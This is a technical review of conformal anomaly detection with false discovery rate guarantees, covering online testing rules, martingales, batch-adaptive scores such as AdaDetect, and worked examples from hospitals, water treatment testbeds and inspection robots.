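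No choice of scale can make an e-value higher than 1/p. If the test score has rank R from the top, at least R of the n + 1 scores are at least as high, so E is at most (n + 1)/R, which equals 1/p. The level for a list is therefore never lower than the lowest BH target that would have flagged the same list, and any difference is the tradeoff for choosing the list afterwards.

### Matching the guarantee to the question

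| Operator's question | Method | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| How often will this detector flag an inlier, at a cutoff fixed in advance? | Beta distribution | A share 1 − δ of calibration sets |
| Will the FDR of this detector stay below a fixed target over many batches? | BH on calibration-conditional p-values | A share 1 − δ of calibration sets, averaged over batches |
| How many of the flags in this batch could be false? | Simultaneous FDP bound | A share 1 − δ of pairs of calibration set and batch, at every threshold |
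| What error level should accompany a list chosen after seeing the data? | E-values | The average ratio of FDP to reported level |
| Will the FDR stay below a fixed target across many sites, each with its own calibration set? | BH on ordinary p-values | The average over calibration sets and batches |

A company that supplies detectors to 200 hospitals may reasonably accept the last guarantee, since its results average out across sites. A single hospital that will use one calibration set for years has more reason to want the second. If each flag leads to an expensive test, the hospital may want the third as well, because it can see the worst plausible share of wasted tests before ordering any.

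## Inputs that arrive one at a time, from 2021

The cutoff in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) depends on all the p-values in a batch, so a user can't tell whether the first image will be flagged until the last one has arrived. A hospital that wants to stop a suspicious slide before a pathologist reads it needs a decision immediately. Rerunning BH after every image doesn't help much, since later images can overturn earlier flags. In the ten-image example, BH flagged an image with a p-value of 0.035 because the limit for the fourth-lowest p-value was 0.04. Ten more images with high p-values would halve that limit and remove the flag.

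Testing a stream in short batches can keep the false discovery rate (FDR) on target within each batch but let it exceed the target over the full series. Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, split simulated series of 1,000 points into ten batches of 100 and ran BH on each with a target FDR of 10%. The FDR within batches was about 10%, but over the full series more than 20% of flags were false on average.

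### Spending an error budget

Online methods set the threshold for each input before seeing its p-value. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, studied rules that treat permitted errors as a budget. Testing an image at a threshold of 0.01 costs 0.01, and every flag earns some budget back. The best-known rule of this kind is LORD. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, give the formula for LORD++, a refinement from 2017. The threshold for image t is

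αₜ = s₀γₜ + (α − s₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + α(γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …).

Here α is the target FDR, s₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions of the earlier flags. The first flag adds α − s₀ to the budget, and each later flag adds α. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, … never increase and sum to 1, so they spread each of these amounts over future tests.

An inlier tested at threshold αₜ triggers a flag with probability at most αₜ, so the expected number of false flags is at most the sum of the thresholds. LORD++ keeps that sum at or below α times the number of flags, or α if there are none. Javanmard and Montanari proved that rules in their class control the FDR throughout the stream if the inliers' p-values are independent of all the others.

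Suppose the hospital has 199 calibration images, so no p-value can be below 0.005. It sets α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0.05, and uses γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

| Image | p-value | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.0250 | No |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.0292 | No |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.0108 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.230 | 0.0558 | No |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.0204 | No |
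| 7 | 0.810 | 0.0109 | No |
| 8 | 0.470 | 0.0069 | No |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.0048 | No |

The threshold for image 5 consists of 0.0017 from the starting budget, 0.0042 from the first flag and 0.05 from the second. With all nine p-values available, BH would have flagged images 2, 4, 6 and 9.

### How the budget runs out

Image 9 has the lowest p-value possible with 199 calibration images, but that p-value is still above the threshold for flagging it. The threshold rises only after a flag, so the hospital will never flag anything again, however unusual the images become.

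Slower spending makes this worse at the start. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard sequence in which γₜ falls only slightly faster than 1/t. With the same α and s₀, and no flags so far, the threshold is below 1/1,001 by the second image. A hospital with 1,000 calibration images that doesn't flag the first image therefore can't flag any later one. With 10,000 calibration images, its first flag would have to come within about the first 20 images.

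Adding each new inlier to the calibration set only delays the problem, because the lowest possible p-value then falls in proportion to 1/t, while the γ's must eventually fall faster than that for their sum to be finite. Randomised p-values have no minimum, so flags are still possible. But in the example, if no more flags occurred, by image 100 an image scoring above the whole calibration set would have only a 0.4% chance of being flagged.

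Another problem is that ordinary conformal p-values with a shared calibration set don't meet the independence condition. Calibration-conditional p-values avoid this problem for a given calibration set, but they are higher, so the budget runs out sooner.

SAFFRON, a variant of LORD, reduces its remaining error allowance only for tests with p-values above a chosen level. Rebjock and colleagues found that it helps mainly when more than half of the inputs are anomalies, which is rare in monitoring.

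### Forgetting old flags

Rebjock and colleagues prevent the stall by discounting the past. At each step, every earlier flag loses a little weight, through multiplication by a factor δ such as 0.99. Their method keeps the expected value of

(discounted false flags) / (discounted flags + η)

at or below α, where η is a small positive number. The threshold then never falls below αη(1 − δ). With α = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, this minimum is 0.001, which conformal p-values can reach with 999 calibration points. With η = 0.1 they would need 9,999.

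This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In a stream without anomalies, every alarm is false, and a minimum threshold of 0.001 produces about one per 1,000 inputs indefinitely. The discounted ratio still averages less than 0.1, because there has usually been no recent flag and the ratio is then close to zero.

The basic proof assumes that the p-values for inliers are independent. A second version allows each p-value to depend on the previous L p-values, and delays the reward for each flag by L steps. If each p-value is still valid on its own, this version controls the modified FDR (mFDR), which is roughly the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags.

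In simulations, the researchers generated 100 series of 20,000 points for each of many anomaly rates, from 1 in 10,000 to 90%. As anomalies became rare, the power of the ordinary rules fell towards zero. The discounted versions still found a substantial share of the anomalies, but a higher proportion of their flags over the whole series were false. The discounted rules had about the same trade-off between power and false flags as a fixed p-value cutoff. Their advantage is that the operator can set an error target without labelled data.

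The researchers also used the Server Machine Dataset, in which 4.16% of time points are anomalous. None of the rules met the ordinary FDR target precisely, though they came closer to the discounted one. The p-values came from a normal distribution fitted to recent readings, so they were not conformal, and the researchers took the smallest p-value across all of a server's measurements. The smallest of several valid p-values is too low on average, so this experiment can't separate errors caused by the rules from errors caused by the p-values.

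### BH on a moving window

Krönert and colleagues kept BH but applied it to the most recent m p-values:

1. Rank the new point among n calibration points, which can come from a sliding window.
2. Put its p-value together with the previous m − 1.
3. Run BH on these m values with a reduced target α′ = α/(1 + (1 − α)/(mπ)), where π is the share of anomalies.
4. Flag the new point if its p-value is within the resulting cutoff.

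The reduced target corrects the excess found with short batches. With m = 100, π = 0.01 and α = 0.1, plain BH would have an mFDR of about 19%, so the method runs BH at 0.053 instead. The matching calibration sizes are each one less than a multiple of 1,900. If anomalies were ten times rarer, the target would be 0.01 and the smallest calibration size would be 9,999.

In theory, controlling the mFDR in each window controls the FDR over an infinitely long series if observations are independent, π is known, and anomalies are so obvious that the detector catches nearly all of them. One step of the argument relies on a numerical pattern that the researchers observed but did not prove. In simulations with π = 0.01, the method met its 10% target only when anomalies were extreme enough to have true p-values below about 1/2,000.

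According to *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection*, a follow-up to this work, a much simpler rule also controls the FDR under the same assumptions when π is known. It uses a fixed cutoff of πα/(1 + π − α) for every input, which is 0.0011 for π = 0.01 and α = 0.1.

Consecutive calibration windows overlap, which makes the p-values dependent. Krönert and colleagues proved that this dependence is of the positive kind that BH requires, and the amount of overlap made no significant difference in their simulations. The calibration size mattered far more. With 100 tests, one anomaly and a target of 0.1, the FDR was 9–11% with 999 calibration points and 13–15% with 1,000.

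The "+1" was left out of the p-value in the hope of gaining power, and as a result one extra clean calibration point can double an inlier's chance of being flagged. With 999 points, a lone flag requires a score above the whole calibration set, whereas with 1,000, one calibration score may be higher. At the recommended calibration sizes, BH makes the same decisions with or without the "+1", so leaving it out gains nothing there, and it raises the FDR at other sizes.

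### Labels that arrive after the decision

Lu and colleagues use the results of later review in two ways. First, they restore the error allowance used to test any input that proves to be an outlier, since flagging it could not have been a false alarm. In the nine-image example, suppose a technician confirms images 2 and 4 as outliers soon after the hospital flags them. This raises the threshold for image 9 from 0.0048 to 0.0053, and the hospital flags it.

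Second, they add each confirmed inlier to the calibration set. If the p-values are randomised and the inliers are exchangeable, this makes the inliers' p-values independent, as in the early online detectors. However, someone must label every input, flagged or not, before the next one arrives. A hospital that could identify the source of every slide that quickly would have little need for the detector. The method better suits problems where the truth soon becomes known anyway, as with many forecasts.

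Independence among inliers is still not enough for the usual proof, because past decisions about outliers affect later thresholds. Lu and colleagues therefore proved mFDR control for a cautious version that grants the reward for a flag only if the flag was false. The more natural version stayed within its target in their simulations, but they have no finite-sample proof for it with conformal p-values.

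They report higher power than existing methods on simulated and real data. In one simulation, feedback raised the average threshold at every outlier rate tested, from 20% to 80%. Feedback would refund less if outliers were rarer, so these rates favour the method.

*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which refunds made no difference. In a stream of 20 CIFAR-10 images, with cars and trucks as inliers and cats as outliers, LORD++, SAFFRON and a feedback version of LORD flagged nothing at a target of 0.1. The paper's own method, which adjusts its threshold after each flag according to the revealed label, flagged eight images, one of them wrongly. This method bounds the share of false flags over a long run even if the stream changes arbitrarily, but 20 images are too few to test that guarantee.

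### What serial correlation does

All of these rules require valid p-values, but readings close together in time tend to be more alike than distant ones. This breaks exchangeability and can raise the false alarm rate well above the cutoff.

Suppose each reading equals the previous one plus an independent random change, equally likely to be up or down. An engineer uses the reading itself as the score and ranks it against the previous nine. If the ten readings were exchangeable, the newest would be the highest 10% of the time, but here it is the highest 18.5% of the time. With the previous 99 readings and a cutoff of 0.01, the false alarm rate is 5.7% instead of 1%, so the relative error is larger with the longer window.

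Ranking the changes instead of the readings would restore the guarantee in this example, because the changes are independent. More generally, a score based on forecast errors can remove much of the correlation if the forecasts are good. Real forecasts usually leave some correlation, and false alarms then tend to cluster.

### Windows that absorb outliers

A sliding calibration window follows gradual changes in normal behaviour, but a persistent fault also enters the calibration data and becomes harder to detect. Suppose the hospital ranks each slide against the previous 199, with a cutoff of 0.05, and an unfamiliar scanner replaces the old one overnight. Its slides all score higher than any from the old scanner, so the hospital flags the first ten. After that, the ten highest scores in the window all come from the new scanner, so the 20th slide has a 50% chance of being flagged and the 100th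 a 10% chance. Once the new scanner's slides fill the window, the hospital flags only 5% of them, the same rate as before the change.

Keeping flagged slides out of the window prevents this but discards the most unusual inliers, as the early work on ships found. Losing these inliers raises the hospital's false alarm rate from 5% to about 10% after it first rebuilds the whole window from unflagged slides, and to about 14% after the next rebuild. Krönert and colleagues avoid both problems in their proof by assuming that a fresh inlier replaces every anomaly in the window, which an operator can do only after identifying the anomalies.

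### Testing the stream as a whole

Sometimes the operator mainly wants to know whether the stream has changed, rather than which inputs are outliers. Conformal martingales test this by betting against the p-values being uniform. The bettor starts with 1 unit and multiplies its wealth by a factor after each input. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the power martingale, whose factor is εp^(ε − 1) for a fixed ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, which averages 1 for uniform p-values, so the bet is fair.

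If the stream is exchangeable and each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, then by Ville's inequality the chance that wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The operator can therefore check after every input without raising this chance.

A single p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, but about eight ordinary inputs typically cancel the gain. Six p-values of 0.05 in a row multiply wealth by 125, which is enough to pass an alarm threshold of 100, although a cutoff of 0.01 would flag none of those inputs. The martingale therefore detects sustained mild changes that individual tests miss, but it usually raises no alarm for an isolated outlier that an individual test would flag.

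Wealth shrinks during long runs of ordinary inputs, which makes later changes slower to detect. After 1,000 such inputs, it is typically so low that raising it to 100 would take about 250 consecutive p-values of 0.05. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer a version that spreads its bets over many possible starting times to detect late changes sooner.

They demonstrated both versions on 2,000 observations, with the anomaly rate rising steadily from 0% to 100% in the second half. They used a fixed calibration set, but note that Ville's bound requires p-values that remain valid given the past. Randomised p-values with a growing comparison set meet this requirement, while p-values from a fixed set don't.

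### A water treatment testbed

In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on several years of data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for security research. They trained a neural network on normal operation in 2015 to reconstruct the readings of 51 sensors and actuators. The score was the increase in the network's average error from one ten-second interval to the next. They set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the calibration scores, which should give about one false alarm every three hours.

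On the 2015 data, the false alarm rate was 0.001 as intended, and the detector caught 20 of 41 attacks. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 had four times the false alarm rate and caught 15 attacks. The count of 20 may be too high, because alarms can coincide with attacks by chance, and only 15 of the 20 alarms identified an affected component. When the detector used only network traffic summaries, its alarms coincided with nine attacks, but the researchers concluded that these matches were due to chance.

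On normal data from 2017, the false alarm rate rose to about 0.01, or three to four alarms an hour. The same few sensors caused the alarms repeatedly, which suggests their normal readings had drifted. Recalibrating the 2015 model with 2017 data restored the false alarm rate on recordings from 2019, but the detector no longer caught attacks effectively. A model retrained on the 2017 data had the same problem. The researchers suspect the plant's configuration had changed. The 2019 recordings last only four hours each and contain five or six attacks, so they give only a rough estimate of the loss of detection power.

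The researchers could not enforce a false alarm rate below 0.001, partly because the calibration set was too small. They cite a view that even one false alarm every six months can be too many for industry. At one test every ten seconds, a conformal guarantee of that low a rate would require about six months of clean calibration data, during which the plant might drift.

### A robot that reads gauges

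*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for robots that photograph industrial gauges. The detector uses two video-prediction models, one trained on successful views and the other on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. A video that both models predict poorly, for example because of glare or blur, counts as out-of-distribution.

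They calibrated the thresholds on 45 successful and 37 failed videos, each about ten seconds long. Each video contributed only its highest score, so correlation between frames within a video did not matter. They used conformal thresholds but did not claim the formal guarantee, because they could not assume that calibration and test videos were exchangeable.

With thresholds at the 90th percentile, the best-balanced score correctly classified about 91% of successes, 92% of known failures and 91% of out-of-distribution videos. Raising the thresholds to the 95th percentile lowered the out-of-distribution figure to 77%. The researchers compared scores and thresholds on the same test videos, so the best results probably overstate accuracy somewhat. With only 53 out-of-distribution videos, sampling error alone means the true rate behind the 91% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 96%.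 All the videos came from two sites within one month, so there was little opportunity for drift.

The team also ran the detector with a Boston Dynamics Spot robot in an office. When a view was too blurry, the robot zoomed in and tried again. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer. This showed that the system could work on a real robot, but the team reported no error rates from the trial.

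No one appears to have published a clinical deployment of an online conformal detector. The medical studies described earlier used stored images, so they can't show how many alarms a pathology department would receive in a normal week or whether its staff would keep responding to them.

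## Scores fitted with test inputs or known outliers, from 2022

Clean images don't show which kind of outlier will arrive, so a score fitted only to them has to cover every kind of departure, which reduces its power. Suppose each image has 50 independent features that follow a standard normal distribution for inliers, and a new scanner raises one of them by two standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a score based on the overall distance from the average inlier catches about 11% of the new scanner's images, while a score based on the affected feature alone catches 64%.

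The hospital doesn't know in advance which feature will change. But if 100 slides in a batch come from the new scanner, they all share the same shift, which can help identify the feature. The hospital may also have kept confirmed outliers from earlier batches. Since 2022, researchers have found ways to fit scores with both kinds of data while keeping the p-values valid.

### Treating calibration and test images alike

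Fitting a score to the calibration images normally makes the p-values invalid, because the score then treats those images differently from the test images. In an extreme case, the hospital trains a classifier to separate the calibration images from the test images, and the classifier memorises both sets. Every test image then scores above every calibration image, so even inliers get the lowest possible p-value.

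The remedy is to require that swapping a calibration image with a test image leave the fitted score function unchanged. The scores of calibration images and test inliers then remain exchangeable, so the usual ranking argument applies. Some methods meet this symmetry condition for all the test images at once. Others fit a separate score function for each test image and meet the condition only for that image.

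### AdaDetect

Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, introduced a method called AdaDetect, which learns from the batch as follows:

1. Split the clean images into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Pool the calibration images with the test images.
3. Train a classifier to separate the fitting set from the pool.
4. Use the classifier's estimated probability that an image belongs to the pool as its score.
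5. Compute conformal p-values from the calibration scores and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH).

The pool includes clean images by design. Inliers in the pool have the same distribution as the fitting set, so the only real difference the classifier can learn is the presence of outliers. If it overfits, it raises the scores of calibration images and test inliers alike, which lowers power but leaves the p-values valid.

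Suppose the hospital has 4,000 fitting images, 1,000 calibration images and a batch of 1,000 with 100 outliers. The pool of calibration and batch images then contains 1,900 inliers. An ideal classifier gives a score of 1,900/5,900, or 0.32, to an image with features that outliers never have. If the features are 100 times as common among outliers as among inliers, the score is 11,900/15,900, or 0.75. The ideal score always rises with how common the features are among outliers relative to inliers. Marandon and colleagues proved that ranking images by this relative frequency gives the highest power for a given ratio of expected false flags to expected flags. The calibration images in the pool therefore don't change the ideal ranking, although they make it harder to learn.

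Each score now depends on the whole batch, but BH at level α still keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below π₀α, where π₀ is the share of inliers, because the p-values are still PRDS, as BH requires. The proof for a fixed score still works because the symmetry condition makes an inlier's rank among the calibration scores independent of the pooled values and the other test scores.

### When the batch helps most

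Marandon and colleagues compared AdaDetect with the method of Bates and colleagues, which fits the score to clean data only. Each of their 100 runs used 5,000 clean points and a batch of 1,000 points, 100 of them outliers, at a target FDR of 0.1. The table gives the average percentage of outliers caught.

| Data set | Isolation forest, clean data only | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
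|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45 | 99 | 85 |
| Credit card fraud | 39 | 85 | 68 |
| KDDCup99 | 56 | 99 | 66 |
| Mammography | 5 | 48 | 43 |
| Musk (molecules) | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| MNIST (4s as inliers, 9s as outliers) | 0 | 3 | 52 |

The average FDR was at most 10% in every case. On MNIST, a small convolutional network raised AdaDetect's power to 93%, while the same kind of network fitted only to clean digits had a power of 3%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the batch. AdaDetect with a random forest also had the highest power in a search for variable stars, where half of each batch of 100 stars were variable. The baseline there scored each star by its distance from the average colour of ordinary stars.

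The best classifier differed between data sets, but keeping whichever one flags the most test inputs would break the guarantee. AdaDetect can instead choose with a trial run, in which some of the fitting inputs act as the calibration set and the real calibration and test inputs together act as the test batch. It keeps the classifier that flags the most inputs in this run. The guarantee still holds because the choice treats calibration and test inputs alike. Tuning a neural network this way raised power from 52% to 74% on KDDCup99 but lowered it from 47% to 42% on mammography.

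Every batch in the table contained 100 outliers. With only one or two, the classifier would have almost nothing to learn from, and Marandon and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler score fitted to clean data may do better. Their theory suggests that AdaDetect approaches the best possible power when the share of outliers is large compared with √(V/m), where m is the batch size and V measures the classifier's flexibility. A more flexible classifier therefore needs more outliers.

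AdaDetect also can't test an image until the whole batch has arrived, and it needs a new classifier for every batch. BH already made the cutoff depend on the other images, and AdaDetect makes each p-value depend on them too. A slide from the new scanner may get a low p-value in a batch with 99 similar slides and an unremarkable one in a batch where no other slide came from that scanner. To find out why the hospital flagged one slide and not an identical one last week, a pathologist would have to look at the rest of both batches.

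### Learning from labelled outliers

A hospital with confirmed outliers could train an ordinary classifier to separate them from clean images and use its output as the score. The p-values would be valid because the calibration images are not used in training. But Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) found in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* that this approach can have less power than ignoring the outliers, especially when there are few outliers and the data have many features.

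Their integrative p-values combine two models, one fitted to clean images and one to known outliers:

1. Rank the new image among the calibration images with the first model, which gives a p-value u₀ for the hypothesis that it is an inlier.
2. Rank it among held-out known outliers with the second model, which gives a p-value u₁ for the hypothesis that it resembles them.
3. Use u₁/u₀ as the score. (Liang and colleagues use the inverse, with low values as unusual.)
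4. Compute the same ratio for every calibration image, as if that image were the new one.
5. Rank the new image's ratio among the calibration ratios to get the final p-value.

Suppose two slides both have u₀ = 0.05. The first looks like a typical known outlier and has u₁ = 0.60, so its score is 12. The second resembles neither group and has u₁ = 0.01, so its score is 0.2. A typical inlier with u₀ = 0.50 and u₁ = 0.01 scores 0.02. The new score separates two slides that are equally unusual under the clean-data model. The final ranking is needed because u₀ and u₁ depend on each other, which leaves their ratio with no known distribution.

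The method can also choose among many models by taking the one with the largest difference in median score between the known outliers and a group made up of the calibration images and the new image. At most one member of this group is an outlier, and the choice doesn't depend on which member is the new image. The method can also reverse a score that rates outliers as less unusual than inliers. For example, reversing the benchmark score with an AUROC of 39 would raise its AUROC to 61.

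In tests on images, integrative p-values often had almost as much power as ordinary p-values with the best model chosen in hindsight, and sometimes more. But that power depends on future outliers resembling past ones. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, simulated batches of 3,000 points and gradually moved half of the labelled outliers away from the outliers in the batch. Integrative p-values did well when the two groups matched, but as the gap grew, their power fell below that of ordinary p-values, which use no labelled outliers.

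BH has no guarantee here, because the ratios and the choice of model can differ from one test image to the next, and the p-values need not be PRDS. Liang and colleagues instead use conditional calibration, a method from Will Fithian and Lihua Lei. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to calibration-conditional p-values.) For each test image i, it works as follows:

1. Treat image i as part of the calibration set, recompute the other p-values, and count how many images BH would flag if image i had a p-value of 0. Call this number Rᵢ.
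2. Make image i a candidate if its real p-value is at most αRᵢ/m.
3. If there are too few candidates to match these counts, remove some at random.

Rᵢ is the same whichever of the n + 1 images is the new one, so it gives no information about the new image's rank. An inlier becomes a candidate with probability at most αRᵢ/m. When it is a candidate, it adds at most 1/Rᵢ on average to the false discovery proportion (FDP) after the random removals, so its expected contribution is at most α/m. The method has to recalculate for every test image and sometimes choose at random which flags to keep.

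### Different splits, different flags

The methods so far split the clean data at random, and a different split can flag different inputs. An analyst could also try several splits and report the most convenient result, which would invalidate the FDR guarantee.

Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, repeat the analysis over several splits and average the evidence. They use e-values because dependent p-values are hard to combine without losing much power, whereas an average of e-values is still an e-value. For each split, the method finds the BH score threshold. An image below the threshold gets an e-value of 0, and an image at or above it gets

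(n + 1) / (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the threshold).

The final step applies e-BH, a version of BH for e-values published by Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas in 2022. Given m e-values and a target α, the rule is:

1. Sort the e-values from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th highest is at least m/(αk).
3. Flag the k inputs with the highest e-values, or nothing if no k qualifies.

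This is the longest list with an error level of at most α under Zhu and Simeone's method, so by the same argument, the FDP is at most α/m times the sum of all the inliers' e-values. If that sum is at most m on average, the FDR is at most α, regardless of how the e-values depend on one another. Bashari and colleagues proved that their averaged e-values meet this condition.

Averaging can also remove flags. Suppose there are 999 calibration images, a batch of 100 test images and a target FDR of 0.1. In one split, ten test images and nine calibration images are above the threshold, so each of the ten gets an e-value of 1,000/10, or 100, which is the minimum for e-BH to flag ten images. If each of the ten passes the threshold in only nine of ten splits, their average e-values fall to 90 and e-BH flags nothing. A stricter threshold within each split can help. If only four calibration images were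 above it, the e-values would be 200, and the ten images would have to pass in only half of the splits. The FDR guarantee holds for any such threshold level fixed in advance.

In a demonstration, Bashari and colleagues analysed the same two-dimensional synthetic data 100 times. With a single split, the flags varied between analyses. Averaging over ten splits flagged the same outliers consistently and made random false flags less likely. The method also works with AdaDetect, and it can give more weight to splits with better models if the weights treat calibration and test images alike. The hospital has to fit a model for every split, and the result is still slightly random unless the hospital uses all possible splits.

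### Using all the clean data at once

In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2026) avoid splitting the clean examples by returning to the full conformal approach of the 1990s, in which every clean example both helps to fit the score and takes part in the ranking. They recommend two versions.

The first version fits one score to all the clean and test images together, without labels. An isolation forest suits this version because it can find unusual points in a mixed sample. BH on the resulting p-values controls the FDR, and e-BH gives the same flags. The method needs only one fit, but it can miss outliers that resemble one another. If 100 slides come from the same new scanner, the detector may treat them as a normal group. A leave-one-out variant prevents a slide from influencing its own score, but the other 99 still do.

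The second version fits a separate score for each test image. The fit must treat that image and the clean images alike, but it can use the other test images more freely, including to choose a model. BH then loses its guarantee, because the p-values come from different rankings and need not be PRDS. Lee and colleagues give an example in which BH exceeds its target. They use e-BH instead, with e-values like those in the previous method, except that the ranking includes all n clean images.

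These e-values often leave part of the error allowance unused. If a test image is an inlier, each of the n + 1 images was equally likely to be in its position. The method works out what would have happened with each image in that position, then raises the e-value as far as it can without raising its average over the n + 1 cases. This can add flags but never removes any.

Lee and colleagues simulated a case with only 150 clean points, each with 50 features, and batches of 50 or 200 points, of which 20% or 40% were outliers. The target FDR was 0.1. The first version had higher power than ordinary split p-values and AdaDetect at every signal strength, and its advantage was largest with 20% outliers. Calibration size probably explains part of this advantage. In a batch of 200, a method that sets aside half of the clean points for fitting must flag either no points or at least 27, while the minimum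 drops to 14 when all 150 clean points are in the ranking.

AdaDetect had the lowest power in these simulations, even with its best split chosen in hindsight. It did far better in its own tests, which used 5,000 clean points and 100 outliers per batch. Here it trained a classifier on 50 features with only 150 clean points and 10 to 80 outliers, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Lee and colleagues also looked for malicious prompts, which try to make a language model produce harmful or undesirable responses. The clean data were 2,000 benign prompts, and each batch contained 80 benign and 20 malicious prompts. The second version chose among 12 models for each prompt and combined the best three. At targets from 0.1 to 0.4, it generally found more malicious prompts than split p-values did with the best of the 12 models chosen in hindsight.

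The amount of computation varies widely. Fitting a separate isolation forest score for each of 100 new images takes about 100 fits per candidate model. The leave-one-out variant with 2,000 clean images would take about 200,000 fits.

### Using location, time or group

Outliers often cluster: network attacks may come mostly in certain hours, and a faulty scanner may affect only one ward. A detector could detect more outliers by dividing the p-values from high-risk hours by a weight greater than 1, but learning the weights from the same p-values can break the FDR guarantee.

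Sun and colleagues solve this by giving each test input a clean partner:

1. Set aside m clean examples, one for each test input, in addition to the fitting and calibration sets.
2. Compute conformal p-values for both members of each pair.
3. Divide both by the same weight, based on the test input's time, location or group.
4. For each threshold t, estimate the FDP as (1 + number of pairs in which the clean partner has the lower value and it is at most t) / (number of pairs in which the test input has the lower value and it is at most t).
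5. Find the highest t for which the estimate is at most α, and flag the test inputs counted in the denominator.

If the test input is an inlier, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the lower value, so false flags should be about as common as below-threshold pairs in which the partner's value is lower. The weights may depend on the batch as long as they would stay the same if the members of a pair were swapped. A pair's weight changes how easily the pair gets below the threshold, but not which of its two values is lower.

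Because of the "1 +" in the estimate, the method flags either no inputs or at least 1/α inputs, which is 20 at a target of 0.05. It therefore can't find a lone outlier, however much clean data the hospital has. The partners also use up much of the clean data. In one experiment with 30,000 clean examples, Sun and colleagues used at least 25,000 as partners, which left at most 2,500 each for fitting and calibration.

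That experiment used CICIDS2017, a public collection of network traffic. Each batch contained 1,000 attacks and between 8,000 and 26,000 normal records, and the side information was the hour of the working day. At a target FDR of 0.05, the method found more attacks on average than AdaDetect with the same kind of classifier, and the gain was largest when attacks were rarest. The method also had higher power than AdaDetect in simulations where outliers made up 60% or 90% of a few short stretches and 1% of the rest.

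The proof requires inliers to have the same distribution at every hour or location. If normal traffic at noon differs from normal traffic at 9 a.m., a test record and its partner may not be exchangeable. The weights also make an attack in a quiet hour harder to detect.

### Inputs that are unusual only in context

Sometimes the context determines what counts as normal. Four hundred bicycle rentals in an hour may be ordinary at 8 a.m. but very strange at 3 a.m., and ranking the count among all hours would miss this. Scoring each count by its distance from a prediction for that hour helps, but the typical prediction error may also vary during the day.

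*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* compares each record mainly with records from similar contexts:

1. Compute an initial score for each record, such as its prediction error.
2. Estimate the share of records at similar hours that have a lower score, with more weight on closer hours.
3. Use this share as the new score and rank it among the calibration records.

The estimate in step 2 uses the calibration data and the record under test, treated alike, and the rest of the batch, weighted to allow for outliers. To decide how close counts as "similar" for each test record, the method treats that record as part of the calibration set and picks the setting that flags the most other records. Each test record therefore has its own score function, so the method uses conditional calibration instead of BH. The FDR guarantee requires the contexts to have the same distribution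 in the calibration set and the batch.

The next table shows FDR and power, averaged over 200 repetitions, at a target FDR of 0.2. The baselines are ordinary conformal p-values and an earlier localised method that uses only the calibration data. The range score measures how far a value falls outside the predicted middle 80%.

| Data and initial score | Ordinary: FDR / power | Earlier localised: FDR / power | New method: FDR / power |
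|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, prediction error | 15.0% / 56.5% | 16.8% / 61.5% | 15.2% / 79.2% |
| House prices, range | 13.3% / 52.9% | 15.3% / 52.0% | 14.0% / 64.2% |
| Bicycle rentals, prediction error | 14.5% / 25.8% | 23.8% / 39.3% | 15.8% / 57.3% |
| Bicycle rentals, range | 14.9% / 38.3% | 20.9% / 38.8% | 16.5% / 50.2% |

The new method had the highest power in every row and stayed below the target. The earlier localised method exceeded the target on bicycle rentals, which the paper attributes to dependence between nearby times.

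Both tests used constructed outliers that suit a localised method, so neither shows how well the method finds naturally occurring outliers. For house prices, the researchers labelled as outliers the 10% of houses with the highest initial scores in each of two price groups. For bicycles, they added a large number of rentals to 10% of the records.

Processing a batch of a few hundred inputs takes up to 30 seconds on one processor core, and the time grows with the square of the batch size. The method also becomes less efficient when the context has many variables, because few records are similar in all of them.

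## Contaminated or shifted calibration data, from 2023

The false alarm guarantee assumes that the calibration set is a clean sample of the legitimate inputs the detector will see. In practice, the calibration images may include a few outliers, which usually make the detector flag too few inputs. Even if the images are clean, the legitimate inputs may have changed since they were collected, which can make the detector flag far too many.

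### Hidden outliers

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration images, and nobody noticed that three of them came from an unfamiliar scanner. All three score higher than any of the 96 inliers. With a cutoff of 0.05, the hospital flags a new image if at most four calibration scores are at least as high. The outliers account for three of those four, so the hospital flags a new inlier only if it has one of the two highest scores among the 97 inliers, counting itself. The false alarm rate is 2/97, or 2.1%, instead of 5%.

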